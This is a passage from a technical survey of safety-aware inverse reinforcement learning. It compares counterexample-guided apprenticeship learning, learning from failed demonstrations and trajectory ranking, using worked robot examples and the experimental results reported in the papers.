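The robot shows why the reset is useful. Let π₀ stay at the start, with counts (0, 0, 0), and let ε = 1 and α = 0.5. The first apprenticeship weights point from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1), which is the reward that tied the detour with the mixed route in the very first example. Suppose the planner resolves every tie in the least helpful way, so it picks the mixed route. That route is exactly 1 away from the expert, within the tolerance, so plain apprenticeship learning accepts it. CEGAL continues as follows, with failing runs again continuing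 to the goal:

| Check | Candidate | Result | inf | New k | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixed route | Unsafe | 0 | 0.5 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Stay at the start | Safe, too far from the expert | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 1, 1)/√2 |
| 3 | Mixed route | Unsafe | 0.5 | 0.75 | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |
| 4 | Detour | Safe, matches the expert | – | – | – |

After the first check, the expert's features minus those of staying put are (0, 1, 1), and the features of staying put minus those of the counterexample are (−1, −1, −1). With k = 0.5, the weighted sum is (−0.5, 0, 0), which gives the weights (−1, 0, 0). The robot then gains nothing by moving. The reset restores the original reward and the original failure, but this time k falls only to 0.75. The sum becomes (−0.25, 0.5, 0.5), which makes the detour strictly the best option.

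The weights on the detour and the goal are zero at k = 0.5 because the failing run also took the detour and reached the goal, so separating the idle robot from it penalises both. If the failing run stopped at the water, its counts would be (1, 1, 0), and the learner would learn the weights (−1, 0, 1)/√2 and choose the detour immediately. Cutting runs short helps when the learner compares failures with the idle robot, although it hid the hazard when the learner compared them with the demonstration.

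Zhou and Li prove that the algorithm always terminates. With their settings, α = 0.5 and σ = 0.00001, it stops after at most 18 failures in a row. But every new safe policy restarts that count and may raise inf by as little as 0.000005, so the worst-case bound is about three million rounds. In their experiments, they stopped the algorithm after 50 rounds.

### Grid world

The first experiment uses an 8 × 8 grid, which the agent crosses from the upper left corner to the lower right. On each step it has a 20 percent chance of moving at random. Some cells are unsafe, and the specification limits the probability of entering one within 64 steps. Four features measure how close the agent is to the two cells with the highest true reward and the two with the lowest.

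| Policy | Probability of entering an unsafe cell |
|---|---|
| Expert | 24.6% |
| Imitation of 10,000 safe demonstrations | 82.6% |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 19.0% |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 4.2% |

The policy learned by imitation had more than three times the expert's risk, although no demonstration entered an unsafe cell. Its learned reward was high at the goal but nearly the same in unsafe cells as in neighbouring ones. With CEGAL and a limit of 20 percent, the learned reward was low in the unsafe cells, as the true reward is.

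Two aspects of the set-up probably contributed to the poor result of plain imitation. An expert with a risk of 24.6 percent would fail about 2,460 times in 10,000 runs, so the demonstrations, which include only successes, are not a fair sample of the expert's behavior. For four features and these settings, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 4,060 demonstrations for 95 percent confidence. But the bound assumes a fair sample, and collecting more successes does not correct the bias.

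Zhou and Li also set a generous tolerance, ε = 10. With γ = 0.99, a feature that always equals 1 has a discounted total of 100, and a single step in an unsafe cell changes each total by at most 1. A policy could therefore cross an unsafe cell on every run and still count as close to the expert.

### Cart-pole

In the cart-pole task, the agent has to keep the pole upright for 200 steps. Zhou and Li call a state unsafe if the pole leans at least 20 degrees to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 units out on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations lasted the full 200 steps without a violation. The risks below come from the model checker, and the average number of steps comes from 5,000 runs in the simulator.

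| Policy | Risk | Average steps (more is better) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

Every CEGAL policy stays within its safety limit, but the safest one does so by letting the pole fall before the cart moves far. Zhou and Li describe the policies with limits from 30 to 10 percent as performing comparably to apprenticeship learning. That slightly overstates their performance, since they last 18 to 28 percent fewer steps. At a limit of 5 percent, the average number of steps drops to about half that of apprenticeship learning.

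A simple baseline for judging the learned rewards is to toss a weighted coin before each run and use either the apprenticeship policy or the safest one. Under a limit of 10 percent, the coin can choose the apprenticeship policy about 20 percent of the time, which gives an average of about 40 steps, compared with 136 for CEGAL. Under a limit of 30 percent, the averages are about 104 steps for the coin and 121 for CEGAL. The search therefore finds better compromises than a random mix of the two policies, especially when the limit is strict.

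The algorithm does not reliably find the best policy, though. The policy from the 25 percent run has a lower risk and a longer average than the policy from the 30 percent run, and would have been acceptable in that run too. The algorithm stops at different places depending on which candidates fail.

### Mountain car

In the mountain-car task, the car has 66 steps to reach the top of the hill on the right. Zhou and Li added speed limits near both edges. In the 2,000 demonstrations, the car obeyed these limits and reached the top in an average of 40 steps.

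| Policy | Risk | Average steps (fewer is better) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | Fails | – |
| CEGAL, limit 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, limit 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, limit 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 4.9% | Fails | 40 |

The apprenticeship policy races up the left slope to store as much energy as possible, and so breaks the speed limit there. The safest policy stays at the bottom of the valley. At a limit of 20 percent, CEGAL's policy never reaches the top in time.

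The task can't fully explain CEGAL's losses at strict limits, although Zhou and Li attribute them to it because a tighter rule leaves the agent fewer options. The demonstrators drove to the top in 40 steps without speeding, and balanced the pole for 200 steps without entering an unsafe state. Unless those runs were unusually lucky, policies that are both safe and effective exist, and CEGAL did not find them. The features may be too coarse to reward such a policy, or the search may have stopped too soon.

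### Running times

Zhou and Li timed each part of a round on grids of increasing size, using a desktop computer with a four-core processor. All times are averages in seconds.

| Grid | States | Optimal policy | Feature expectations | Model checking | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.014 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 0.014 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3.12 | 0.035 |
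| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 6.52 | 25.88 | 22.88 | 1.59 |

A round on the largest grid takes just under a minute, so 50 rounds take about 47 minutes. Finding the counterexample is the fastest step at every grid size, but it can become slow when p* is large because the list of failing paths grows long. Zhou and Li suggest using a smaller p* for this step only, so that the learner gets just the most likely failures.

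### Where the guarantee comes from

Zhou and Li prove that if π₀ is safe, CEGAL returns a policy that satisfies the specification and is at least as close to the expert as π₀. This follows because the algorithm returns either a candidate that has just passed the check or the member of Π closest to the expert, and Π contains only π₀ and policies that passed.

This argument does not depend on the learned reward. If the learner chose its weights at random, the returned policy would be just as safe, though probably much less useful. The counterexamples improve the chance of finding a good candidate that passes. In the worst case, the algorithm returns π₀, which may be a policy that never moves the robot.

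The theorem therefore gives no assurance about a new policy trained on the reward. The robot's final weights, (−1, 2, 2)/3, give the detour a return of 4/3, the short route 1/3, and staying put 0. The detour is the best route, but if someone closes it, a robot trained on this reward will take the short route across the wet floor, even though staying at the start would be safe.

The mismatch is worse when CEGAL gives up. It does so immediately after a candidate fails, so the latest weights have just produced an unsafe policy. The policy it returns either comes from an earlier round or is π₀, which no learned reward produced. An engineer who wants to reuse a reward should at least store the weights that produced each safe policy, and check every policy trained on them in a new environment.

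The guarantee also holds only for the model that the verifier checked. In the grid world, that model is the environment itself. For cart-pole and mountain-car, Zhou and Li did not have the exact dynamics, so they built the MDPs from sampled data. The reported risks were calculated for these MDPs, and the simulator runs measured how long the policies lasted. A policy with a 7.2 percent risk in the model could have a higher or lower risk in the simulator.

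The error can be larger than it seems. Suppose the robot slips onto the wet floor in 4 of 100 trial runs, and the model uses the observed rate of 4 percent. The policy passes at a limit of 5 percent, but the data are also consistent with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. Checking many candidates makes this worse, because a policy is more likely to pass if the model happens to underestimate its risk. Counting violations in fresh simulator runs would be an easy way to test the final policy.

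### Later work

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a student project, extends CEGAL to two agents that share a grid but do not interact. With a risk limit of 25 percent, the agents' risks fell from 92 and 87 percent to 34 and 26 percent. Both are still above the limit, which the theorem should make impossible. Either the implementation departs from the algorithm or the figures include policies from before the final one. Computation time also rises steeply, because the model must cover every combination of the agents' positions. A 16 × 16 grid has 65,536 joint states, and one round takes about 106 minutes.

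Zhou and Li later moved away from linear rewards. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) lists the restriction to a weighted sum of state features as a limitation of their earlier method. In the newer method, an engineer writes the reward as a short program with some numbers left blank, and the algorithm infers those numbers from demonstrations. The program can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has already unlocked a door. The engineer can also constrain the numbers, for example by requiring that no event has a larger reward than reaching the goal. These constraints apply to the reward, whereas CEGAL's specification applies to the policy.

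Other methods keep a formal safety requirement but don't use inverse reinforcement learning. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a trained policy with a safety controller, which looks several steps ahead and takes over if the policy's next action would leave no safe continuation. These interventions become training data for the policy. To preserve performance, the method looks for the safe trajectories that the original policy was most likely to produce. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) uses a similar loop in which the learner can also query the demonstrator, and each counterexample from the verifier leads to new training data for the policy.

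Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, name CEGAL as the closest earlier work to their own. Like CEGAL, their method infers a reward, but it calculates the reward from each demonstration's robustness scores on a set of formal requirements. States in demonstrations that violate the requirements receive negative rewards. The method works in continuous spaces and updates the reward as the agent explores, so it can learn from behaviour that is better than anything the demonstrators showed.

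## Maximum-entropy methods that learn from failures

CEGAL always computes the best policy for the current reward. Maximum-entropy methods instead assume that trajectories with higher returns are more likely, so an expert who prefers the detour may still sometimes take the short route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends this approach to failed demonstrations. Its method, IRLF, has no verifier and needs two sets of trajectories, one labelled as successes and one as failures. The counterexamples from a search can serve as the failures.

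### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can match an expert's feature expectations. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, chooses the most random of them, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. It solves

maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E,

where μ_E is the expert's feature expectations and the causal entropy H(π) measures how random the agent's choices are:

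H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The entropy of a whole trajectory would also include the randomness of the environment, which causal entropy leaves out. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. If the robot slipped half the time on the wet floor, that uncertainty alone would give the short route an entropy bonus of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

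To solve the problem, the algorithm replaces the matching constraint with a weighted penalty, which gives the Lagrangian

L(π, w) = H(π) + w · (μ(π) − μ_E).

For fixed w, the best policy maximises its expected return w · μ(π) plus its entropy. The penalty weights therefore act as reward weights. The policy follows from the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = w · f(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

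V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action in a state, and V is the value of the state. An ordinary Bellman equation sets V to the highest Q, but the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) gives every action some weight. An action whose Q is higher than another's by 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

The gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to w, once the policy is optimal for w, is the difference between two sets of feature expectations, μ(π) − μ_E. The algorithm takes a small step against it:

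w ← w − α(μ(π) − μ_E).

If the policy visits the wet floor more often than the expert does, the algorithm lowers the weight on the wet floor. It then computes a new policy and repeats until the policy's visit frequencies match the expert's.

Take the robot with only the short route and the detour, and let p be the probability of the detour. The soft Bellman equations give

p = 1 / (1 + exp(w₁ − w₂)).

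Suppose the expert takes the detour nine times in ten, so μ_E = (0.1, 0.9, 1). With all weights at zero, p is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.4, −0.4, 0), so the weight on the wet floor falls and the weight on the detour rises. The weights converge to w ≈ (−1.1, 1.1, 0), where p = 0.9. If the expert always took the detour, no finite weights would match μ_E exactly, and the weights would keep growing in magnitude.

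Repeated demonstrations are more informative under this model than under the assumption of an optimal expert. Under the reward (0, 1, 1), the detour and the mixed route tie, and an optimal expert may break the tie the same way every time. A maximum-entropy expert would choose each equally often, so a hundred detours in a row would be extremely unlikely. Once the mixed route is available, the algorithm therefore gives the wet floor a negative weight even without any failures in its data.

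But it would do the same to a dry side room that the expert had no reason to enter. The demonstrations alone don't show which unvisited places are dangerous, but failures can supply that information.

### Adding the failures

Some work on learning from failed attempts predates 2016. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes a 2011 method by Grollman and Billard that required someone to sort the failures by hand into attempts that overshot the goal and attempts that fell short. IRLF needs only the labels "success" and "failure", but its reward must be a weighted sum of known features.

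Let μ̂_D and μ̂_F be the average feature totals in the successful and failed demonstrations. The two sets may begin in different states, so let μ_D(π) and μ_F(π) be the policy's feature expectations from the starting states of each set. The policy should make μ_D(π) match μ̂_D and μ_F(π) differ from μ̂_F.

Shiarlis and colleagues considered two direct ways to do this and rejected both. The first requires a gap αₖ for every feature k,

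|μ̂_F,k − μ_F,k(π)| > αₖ,

and makes the gaps as large as possible. The absolute value makes this constraint nonlinear. A policy may visit the wet floor much more or much less often than the failures do, but nothing in between, so the allowed policies fall into separate groups.

The second adds θ · (μ_F(π) − μ̂_F) to the objective and optimises the vector θ together with the policy. This takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm would have to recompute μ_F(π) every time it updated the policy inside the soft Bellman equations.

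Their solution is to give the difference a name, z, and treat it as a variable of its own:

maximise H(π) + θ · z − (λ/2)‖θ‖² over π, θ and z

subject to μ_D(π) = μ̂_D and μ_F(π) − μ̂_F = z.

The constant λ limits the size of θ. The Lagrangian has one set of multipliers for each constraint, w_D for the successes and w_F for the failures:

L = H(π) + θ · z − (λ/2)‖θ‖² + w_D · (μ_D(π) − μ̂_D) + w_F · (μ_F(π) − μ̂_F − z).

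Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives θ = w_F, and doing the same for θ gives z = λθ. Together with the second constraint, this means

w_F = (μ_F(π) − μ̂_F) / λ.

The policy again follows from the soft Bellman equations, now with the reward R(s) = (w_D + w_F) · f(s). (The printed dual objective omits the θ · z term, but the formula for w_F is correct.)

Each iteration has five steps:

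1. Compute the soft policy for the weights w_D + w_F.
2. Compute its feature expectations from both sets of starting states.
3. Take a gradient step on the success weights: w_D ← w_D − α(μ_D(π) − μ̂_D).
4. Set w_F to its formula.
5. Multiply λ by a factor below 1, unless it has reached a chosen minimum.

The last step, called annealing, is meant to keep learning stable. The success weights change gradually, but the failure weights can change abruptly, and each set affects the policy used to compute the other. λ starts large, so the failures have almost no influence at first, and their influence grows as λ falls.

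### The robot with failures only

Suppose the robot has no successful demonstrations, and every failed run took the short route, so μ̂_F = (1, 0, 1). Let λ = 1. With all weights at zero, p = 0.5 and the policy's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5, 1), which gives

w_F = (−0.5, 0.5, 0).

The detour's return is now 1 higher than the short route's, so its probability p rises to 0.73. This moves the policy further from the failures, so the weights grow to (−0.73, 0.73, 0) and p rises to 0.81. The next values of p are 0.835 and 0.842, and it settles near 0.84. A smaller λ would push p closer to 1.

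The imitation update slows down as the policy approaches the expert, but the failure update gets stronger as the policy moves away from the failures. The method therefore reacts quickly to failures, but its result can depend on where the algorithm starts.

### Is the problem convex?

The abstract in Oxford's repository record for *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (2016) describes the formulation as "remaining convex". A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and the allowed solutions form a convex set. Such a problem has no lower peaks where an algorithm that climbs the objective could get stuck.

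Even standard maximum causal entropy IRL is not convex in the action probabilities, as Gleave and Toyer note. Researchers usually avoid this problem by optimising the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of each state–action pair. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this change of variables to make a related imitation problem convex. The same change works here when there are no failures, because the entropy is concave in the occupancy measure and the feature expectations are linear in it.

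The failures add a term of the opposite shape. For a fixed z, the best θ is z/λ. Substituting it into the objective leaves

H(π) + ‖μ_F(π) − μ̂_F‖² / (2λ).

The algorithm maximises the squared distance, which is convex, so its sum with the entropy can have more than one peak when λ is small. If λ is large, the entropy dominates and the sum may still have a single peak.

The two-route robot shows when this happens. Suppose half the failed runs took the short route and half took the detour, perhaps because the robot bumped into someone there. Then μ̂_F = (0.5, 0.5, 1), and without successes the objective is

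H(p) + (p − 0.5)² / λ,

where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the second derivative is −4 + 2/λ, which is positive when λ is below 1/2. The even split is then the worst policy nearby, with a peak on either side. At λ = 0.25, the stable solutions are p ≈ 0.98 and p ≈ 0.02. The robot ends up almost always dry or almost always on the wet floor, depending on which way the initial weights lean. The claim of convexity is therefore wrong in general, and annealing can take a problem from one peak to two as λ falls.

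The derivation has a related flaw. The Lagrangian contains the term (θ − w_F) · z, which grows without limit as z increases if θ is even slightly larger than w_F. The point where the derivatives vanish is therefore a saddle point, not a maximum, so the usual argument that solving the dual solves the original problem does not apply. IRLF may still work well as an iterative procedure, but it doesn't have the guarantees of convex optimisation.

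*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) is a later, more explicit version of the same idea, which learns a policy that moves as far as possible from undesirable demonstrations. It looks for a reward that is low on those demonstrations, with a penalty ψ to keep the reward from growing. Hoang et al. prove that this amounts to maximising a distance that depends on ψ. If the reward is linear and the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², the distance is exactly IRLF's squared term. They describe their final training objective as neither convex nor concave.

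### When failures cannot change the result

IRLF requires the policy to match the successes exactly. If the successes and failures begin in the same states and use the same features, then μ_F(π) = μ_D(π). Every policy that satisfies this constraint therefore has μ_F(π) = μ̂_D, so its distance from the failures is fixed at ‖μ̂_D − μ̂_F‖. The failure term is then constant, and IRLF finds the same solution as standard maximum causal entropy IRL.

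The success weights cancel whatever the failure weights add beyond the total needed to match the expert. For example, if the expert takes the detour nine times in ten and every failure takes the short route, the policy matches the expert when the detour's return exceeds the short route's by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. At λ = 1, the failure weights contribute 1.8 of this difference and the success weights contribute the other 0.4. At λ = 0.5, the failure weights contribute 3.6, so the success weights must contribute −1.4.

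In this example, the cancellation breaks down once λ falls below 0.18. The updates stop converging because each change in the policy changes the failure weights by more than the success weights can correct. The minimum value of λ therefore matters as much as the speed of annealing.

A verifier that searches from the same starting state as the expert supplies this kind of data. Its counterexamples could change how fast IRLF learns, but not what it learns if it converges. The trained robot would still take the short route one time in ten, like the expert, even if the specification allowed only one time in twenty.

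IRLF can avoid this in at least two ways. The failures can come from other starting states, where the successes restrict the policy less. Or the designer can describe failures with different features from those used for successes, a possibility Shiarlis and colleagues mention for future work. Suppose the success features record only whether the robot reaches the goal, and the failure features record only the wet floor. Both routes then match the successes, so the failures can determine which route the policy prefers. At λ = 0.25, the probability of the detour rises to 0.98, making the policy safer than the expert.

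A third option is to stop requiring an exact match. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimise

KL(d ‖ d_G) − b · KL(d ‖ d_B),

where d is the learned policy's occupancy measure, d_G and d_B are those of the good and bad data, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They prove that the objective is convex in d as long as b is at most 1, which means that the bad data count no more than the good. Both divergences contain the same curved term, and subtracting a smaller share of it leaves a convex function.

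If the two-route robot takes the detour in 90% of the good runs and 50% of the bad runs, then with b = 0.5 the odds of the detour become 9² = 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. This solution is unique and safer than the good data. At b = 1, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward ln(d_G/d_B), which is high where good runs are common and bad runs are rare.

Treating frequent behaviour as good behaviour causes problems more generally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several imperfect demonstrators whose maximum shortfall from the best possible return is known. The paper constructs datasets on which its own method's error can be made arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy estimator's error stays above a fixed constant. The demonstrations are imperfect rather than labelled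 as failures, but an expert who is not safe enough presents the same difficulty.

### Partial failures

A failed run is rarely wrong in every respect. The mixed route's only fault is the wet floor, but the label "failure" applies to the whole run.

Without successes, IRLF also cannot determine whether the robot should avoid the water or the detour, because avoiding either makes it less like the failures. Suppose all three routes are available and every failure took the mixed route, with counts (1, 1, 1). At λ = 1, the short route and the detour each have probability 0.37, and the mixed route has probability 0.26. At λ = 0.25, there are again two stable solutions. In one, the robot takes the detour about 96 percent of the time. In the other, it takes the short route across the wet floor about as often.

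Successful demonstrations resolve this. Shiarlis and colleagues argue that if successes and failures agree on a feature, matching the successes also brings the policy close to the failures on that feature, so its failure weight shrinks. Features on which the two sets differ keep a large failure weight. If the robot matches demonstrations of the detour, its counts are (0, 1, 1), and the failure weights become

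w_F = (−1, 0, 0) / λ.

These methods penalise the wet floor but not the detour. Other methods use timing to determine which states to penalise. *TW-CRL* (2025), for example, treats each failed run as a gradual approach to a trap state at the end of the run.

### Simulated navigation

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a small grid where a robot must reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Twenty yes-or-no features describe the robot's horizontal and vertical distance from the target and the obstacle. They wrote one reward for the successful demonstrator and another for the failed one, and generated demonstrations from a maximum-entropy policy for each. A good learner should score high on the success reward and low on the failure reward when starting from states absent from the training data.

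They compared IRLF with standard maximum causal entropy IRL over 20 runs of 60 iterations each, in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Success reward | Failure reward | IRLF compared with standard IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Better on the success reward, similar on the failure reward |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target | Better on the success reward |
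| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Better on both |

In the overlapping scenario, IRLF also collected more of the failure reward, because reaching the target counts towards it. This seems like the right compromise. In the complementary scenario, its policy scored lower on the failure reward than the successful demonstrations, which were not designed to avoid the obstacle.

The learned rewards help explain the results in the contrasting scenario. Standard IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, much like the reward in Zhou and Li's grid world that did not account for the unsafe cells. IRLF gave the obstacle and its surroundings a low reward. It kept its advantage when the number of starting states for the successes rose from 5 to 50, 200 and 2,000 while the number for the failures stayed at 5.

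The three main comparisons are harder to interpret than they look. According to the paper, each run draws one set of training states and computes both kinds of feature expectations from it. If the successes and failures shared their starting states, both methods should eventually reach the same policy, so the differences after 60 iterations would have to come from incomplete convergence. Those differences would still be useful in practice, but would depend on when training stops and how λ changes during training.

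The failed demonstrator is also unusually informative, because in the contrasting and complementary scenarios it deliberately drives at the obstacle. A counterexample from a verifier usually comes from a policy that breaks a rule while trying to do the task, which is closest to the overlapping scenario.

### The factory and the telepresence robot

The second test was a standard planning problem in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts, A and B. It has 512 states and 10 actions, some of which have uncertain outcomes. The two demonstrators' rewards differed most on joining the parts, at 0.4 for the successful demonstrator and −2 for the failed one. Both rewarded painting and cleaning part A, so the failures were only partial. Over 15 runs, IRLF came very close to the expert's value on the success reward and scored higher than standard IRL. On the failure reward, it scored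 lower than standard IRL.

The third test used data from a real telepresence robot, which lets a remote user move around and talk to people. An expert drove it towards one person while avoiding another in a socially acceptable way. Motion capture recorded 47 such trajectories in a 5 by 5 metre area. For safety, the researchers produced the 59 failed trajectories in a simulator, where they deliberately ran into people, followed them or stood next to them. The resulting model had 837,808 states and 1,401 features.

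Nobody knows the true reward for polite driving, so Shiarlis and colleagues had nothing to score the learned policies against. They ran standard IRL separately on the successes and the failures, treated the two learned rewards as ground truth, and repeated the comparison on new demonstrations generated from these rewards. Over six runs, IRLF did substantially better than standard IRL on the success reward and about the same on the failure reward. Without annealing, IRLF visibly oscillated before it converged.

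This shows that the method can handle a large model with features from real recordings. It is weaker evidence about social behaviour, because the "true" rewards were weighted sums of the same features that the learners used. A rule of politeness that those features miss could not have affected the scores. The researchers left running a learned policy on the robot for future work.

### The cost of failed demonstrations

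Zhou and Li object that IRLF needs many failed demonstrations, which can be very costly to obtain. This matters less if the failures come from a simulator, as they did for the telepresence robot, or from a falsifier or model checker.

The number of failures still affects the quality of the reward. IRLF uses only the average of the failures' features, μ̂_F. For a feature that is either 0 or 1 in each run, such as whether the robot touched the wet floor, 25 independent failures give this average a standard error of up to 0.1. The formula for w_F divides by λ, so the standard error in the weight is up to 0.1 at λ = 1 and up to 1 at λ = 0.1. A smaller λ gives the failures more influence, but it also requires more of them to keep the weight equally accurate.

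Averaging can also hide information that a single failure would show, as it did when the robot's short and mixed routes were combined. CEGAL compares each counterexample separately with the safe policies, so a single unusual counterexample can change the reward it learns. IRLF is probably better suited to large collections of ordinary failures than to the few extreme cases that a falsifier finds.

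### Bayesian and deep variants

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Treating a demonstrated action as at least as good as the alternatives restricts the reward weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. A demonstration of the detour implies w₂ ≥ w₁, while a failure on the short route, read the same way, implies w₁ ≥ w₂. The method favours weights whose optimal policy implies half-spaces similar to those of the successes and different from those of the failures. It samples the weights in proportion to their probability and learns the features with a neural network.

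The data came from people who used virtual-reality controllers to make a simulated robot grasp objects, and a physics engine determined whether each grasp held. There were 87 successes and 33 failures for boxes, and 76 and 44 for mugs. Failed grasps often differed from successful ones only in the last few steps. With two successes for every failure, the better of the two versions had a reward error of 0.72 percent for boxes and 2.44 percent for mugs. Maximum-entropy IRL, which was trained on only the successes and so had a third fewer demonstrations, had errors of 3.99 and 5.77 percent.

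Those are large improvements, but Xie and colleagues defined the true reward from the positions the gripper reached in successful demonstrations. The score therefore measures how closely the robot follows the successful grasps, which isn't quite the same as how often it holds the object.

In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) combined IRLF with a neural-network reward. They applied the formula for w_F to the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer instead of hand-written features. A person divided the task into subgoals. Whenever the learning agent took too long to reach one, its attempt was added to the failed set and the person demonstrated that part. This is close to the counterexample loop, except that a failure here means being slow or getting stuck, which may be safe.

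Pan and colleagues' method needed fewer demonstration steps than standard maximum-entropy IRL in grid worlds and in a car-parking task with about 5,000 states. But they did not compare versions with and without the failure term, so the improvement could have come entirely from the subgoals and the extra demonstrations.

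## Ranking and classifying trajectories

CEGAL and IRLF both compute a new policy every time they change the reward. An approach that takes less computation is to pair each safe trajectory with each unsafe one and fit a reward that gives the safe one the higher return. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced one such method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which learns from trajectories ranked from worst to best.

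### The ranking loss

T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of how people choose between two options. For a safe trajectory τ⁺ and an unsafe one τ⁻, let Δ = G(τ⁺) − G(τ⁻) be the difference between their returns. According to the model, someone prefers the safe trajectory with probability

P = exp G(τ⁺) / (exp G(τ⁺) + exp G(τ⁻)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The learner minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all pairs:

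L = Σ ln(1 + exp(−Δ))

A pair adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss if its safe and unsafe trajectories have equal returns. It adds only 0.05 if the safe trajectory's return is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is lower by 3. The all-zero reward fits any set of demonstrations, but it has a high loss here because it ties every pair. The same loss is commonly used to train reward models for language models.

Once the learner has the pairs, fitting the reward is an ordinary classification problem. The learner needs no model of the environment and doesn't have to compute a policy until it has fitted the reward.

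The T-REX researchers tested the method on eight Atari games. For each game they took 12 trajectories from partly trained agents, ranked them by true score, and trained a neural network to predict rewards from screen images with the score hidden. An agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 84. In Hero it scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

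None of these tests involved a safety rule. A verifier's labels also contain less information than a ranking. Ranking twelve trajectories gives 66 ordered pairs, while labeling six of them safe and six unsafe gives 36, none of which compares two safe trajectories. But a verifier is probably more accurate than the paid workers who ranked the Atari videos. The workers ordered only 63 to 88 percent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

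### Why the weights keep growing

With a linear reward, Δ = w · d, where d is the difference between the two trajectories' feature counts. For the robot's detour and short route, d = (−1, 1, 0). Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in this direction, so w = (−c, c, 0) and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−2c)). The loss is 0.13 at c = 1 and 0.02 at c = 2, and keeps falling as c grows. Whenever some reward separates all the pairs, doubling its weights doubles every Δ and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

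Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on this loss makes the direction of the weights converge to the maximum-margin direction, which CEGAL's safety margin would select for the same trajectories. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, and showed that it doesn't hold for losses whose tails decay too slowly. These theorems don't cover most reward networks, which are nonlinear.

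Convergence is very slow, as Soudry and colleagues also showed. Add the mixed route as a second unsafe trajectory, so that the maximum-margin direction is (−1, 0, 0), which penalises only the wet floor. Gradient descent with steps of size 1 gives approximately these weights:

| Steps | Weights (wet floor, detour, goal) | Extra stretches of detour that outweigh one puddle |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | (−5, 1.6, 0) | 4 |
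| 20,000 | (−10, 2.2, 0) | 5 |
| 460 million | (−20, 2.9, 0) | 7 |

After 20,000 steps the loss is about 0.00005, but the robot would still walk through a puddle to get five more stretches of detour. Most engineers would have stopped training long before then. In practice, the stopping time or a penalty on large weights determines the reward. For example, adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss with λ = 0.1 gives w ≈ (−1.9, 0.7, 0), under which three more stretches are enough to outweigh a puddle.

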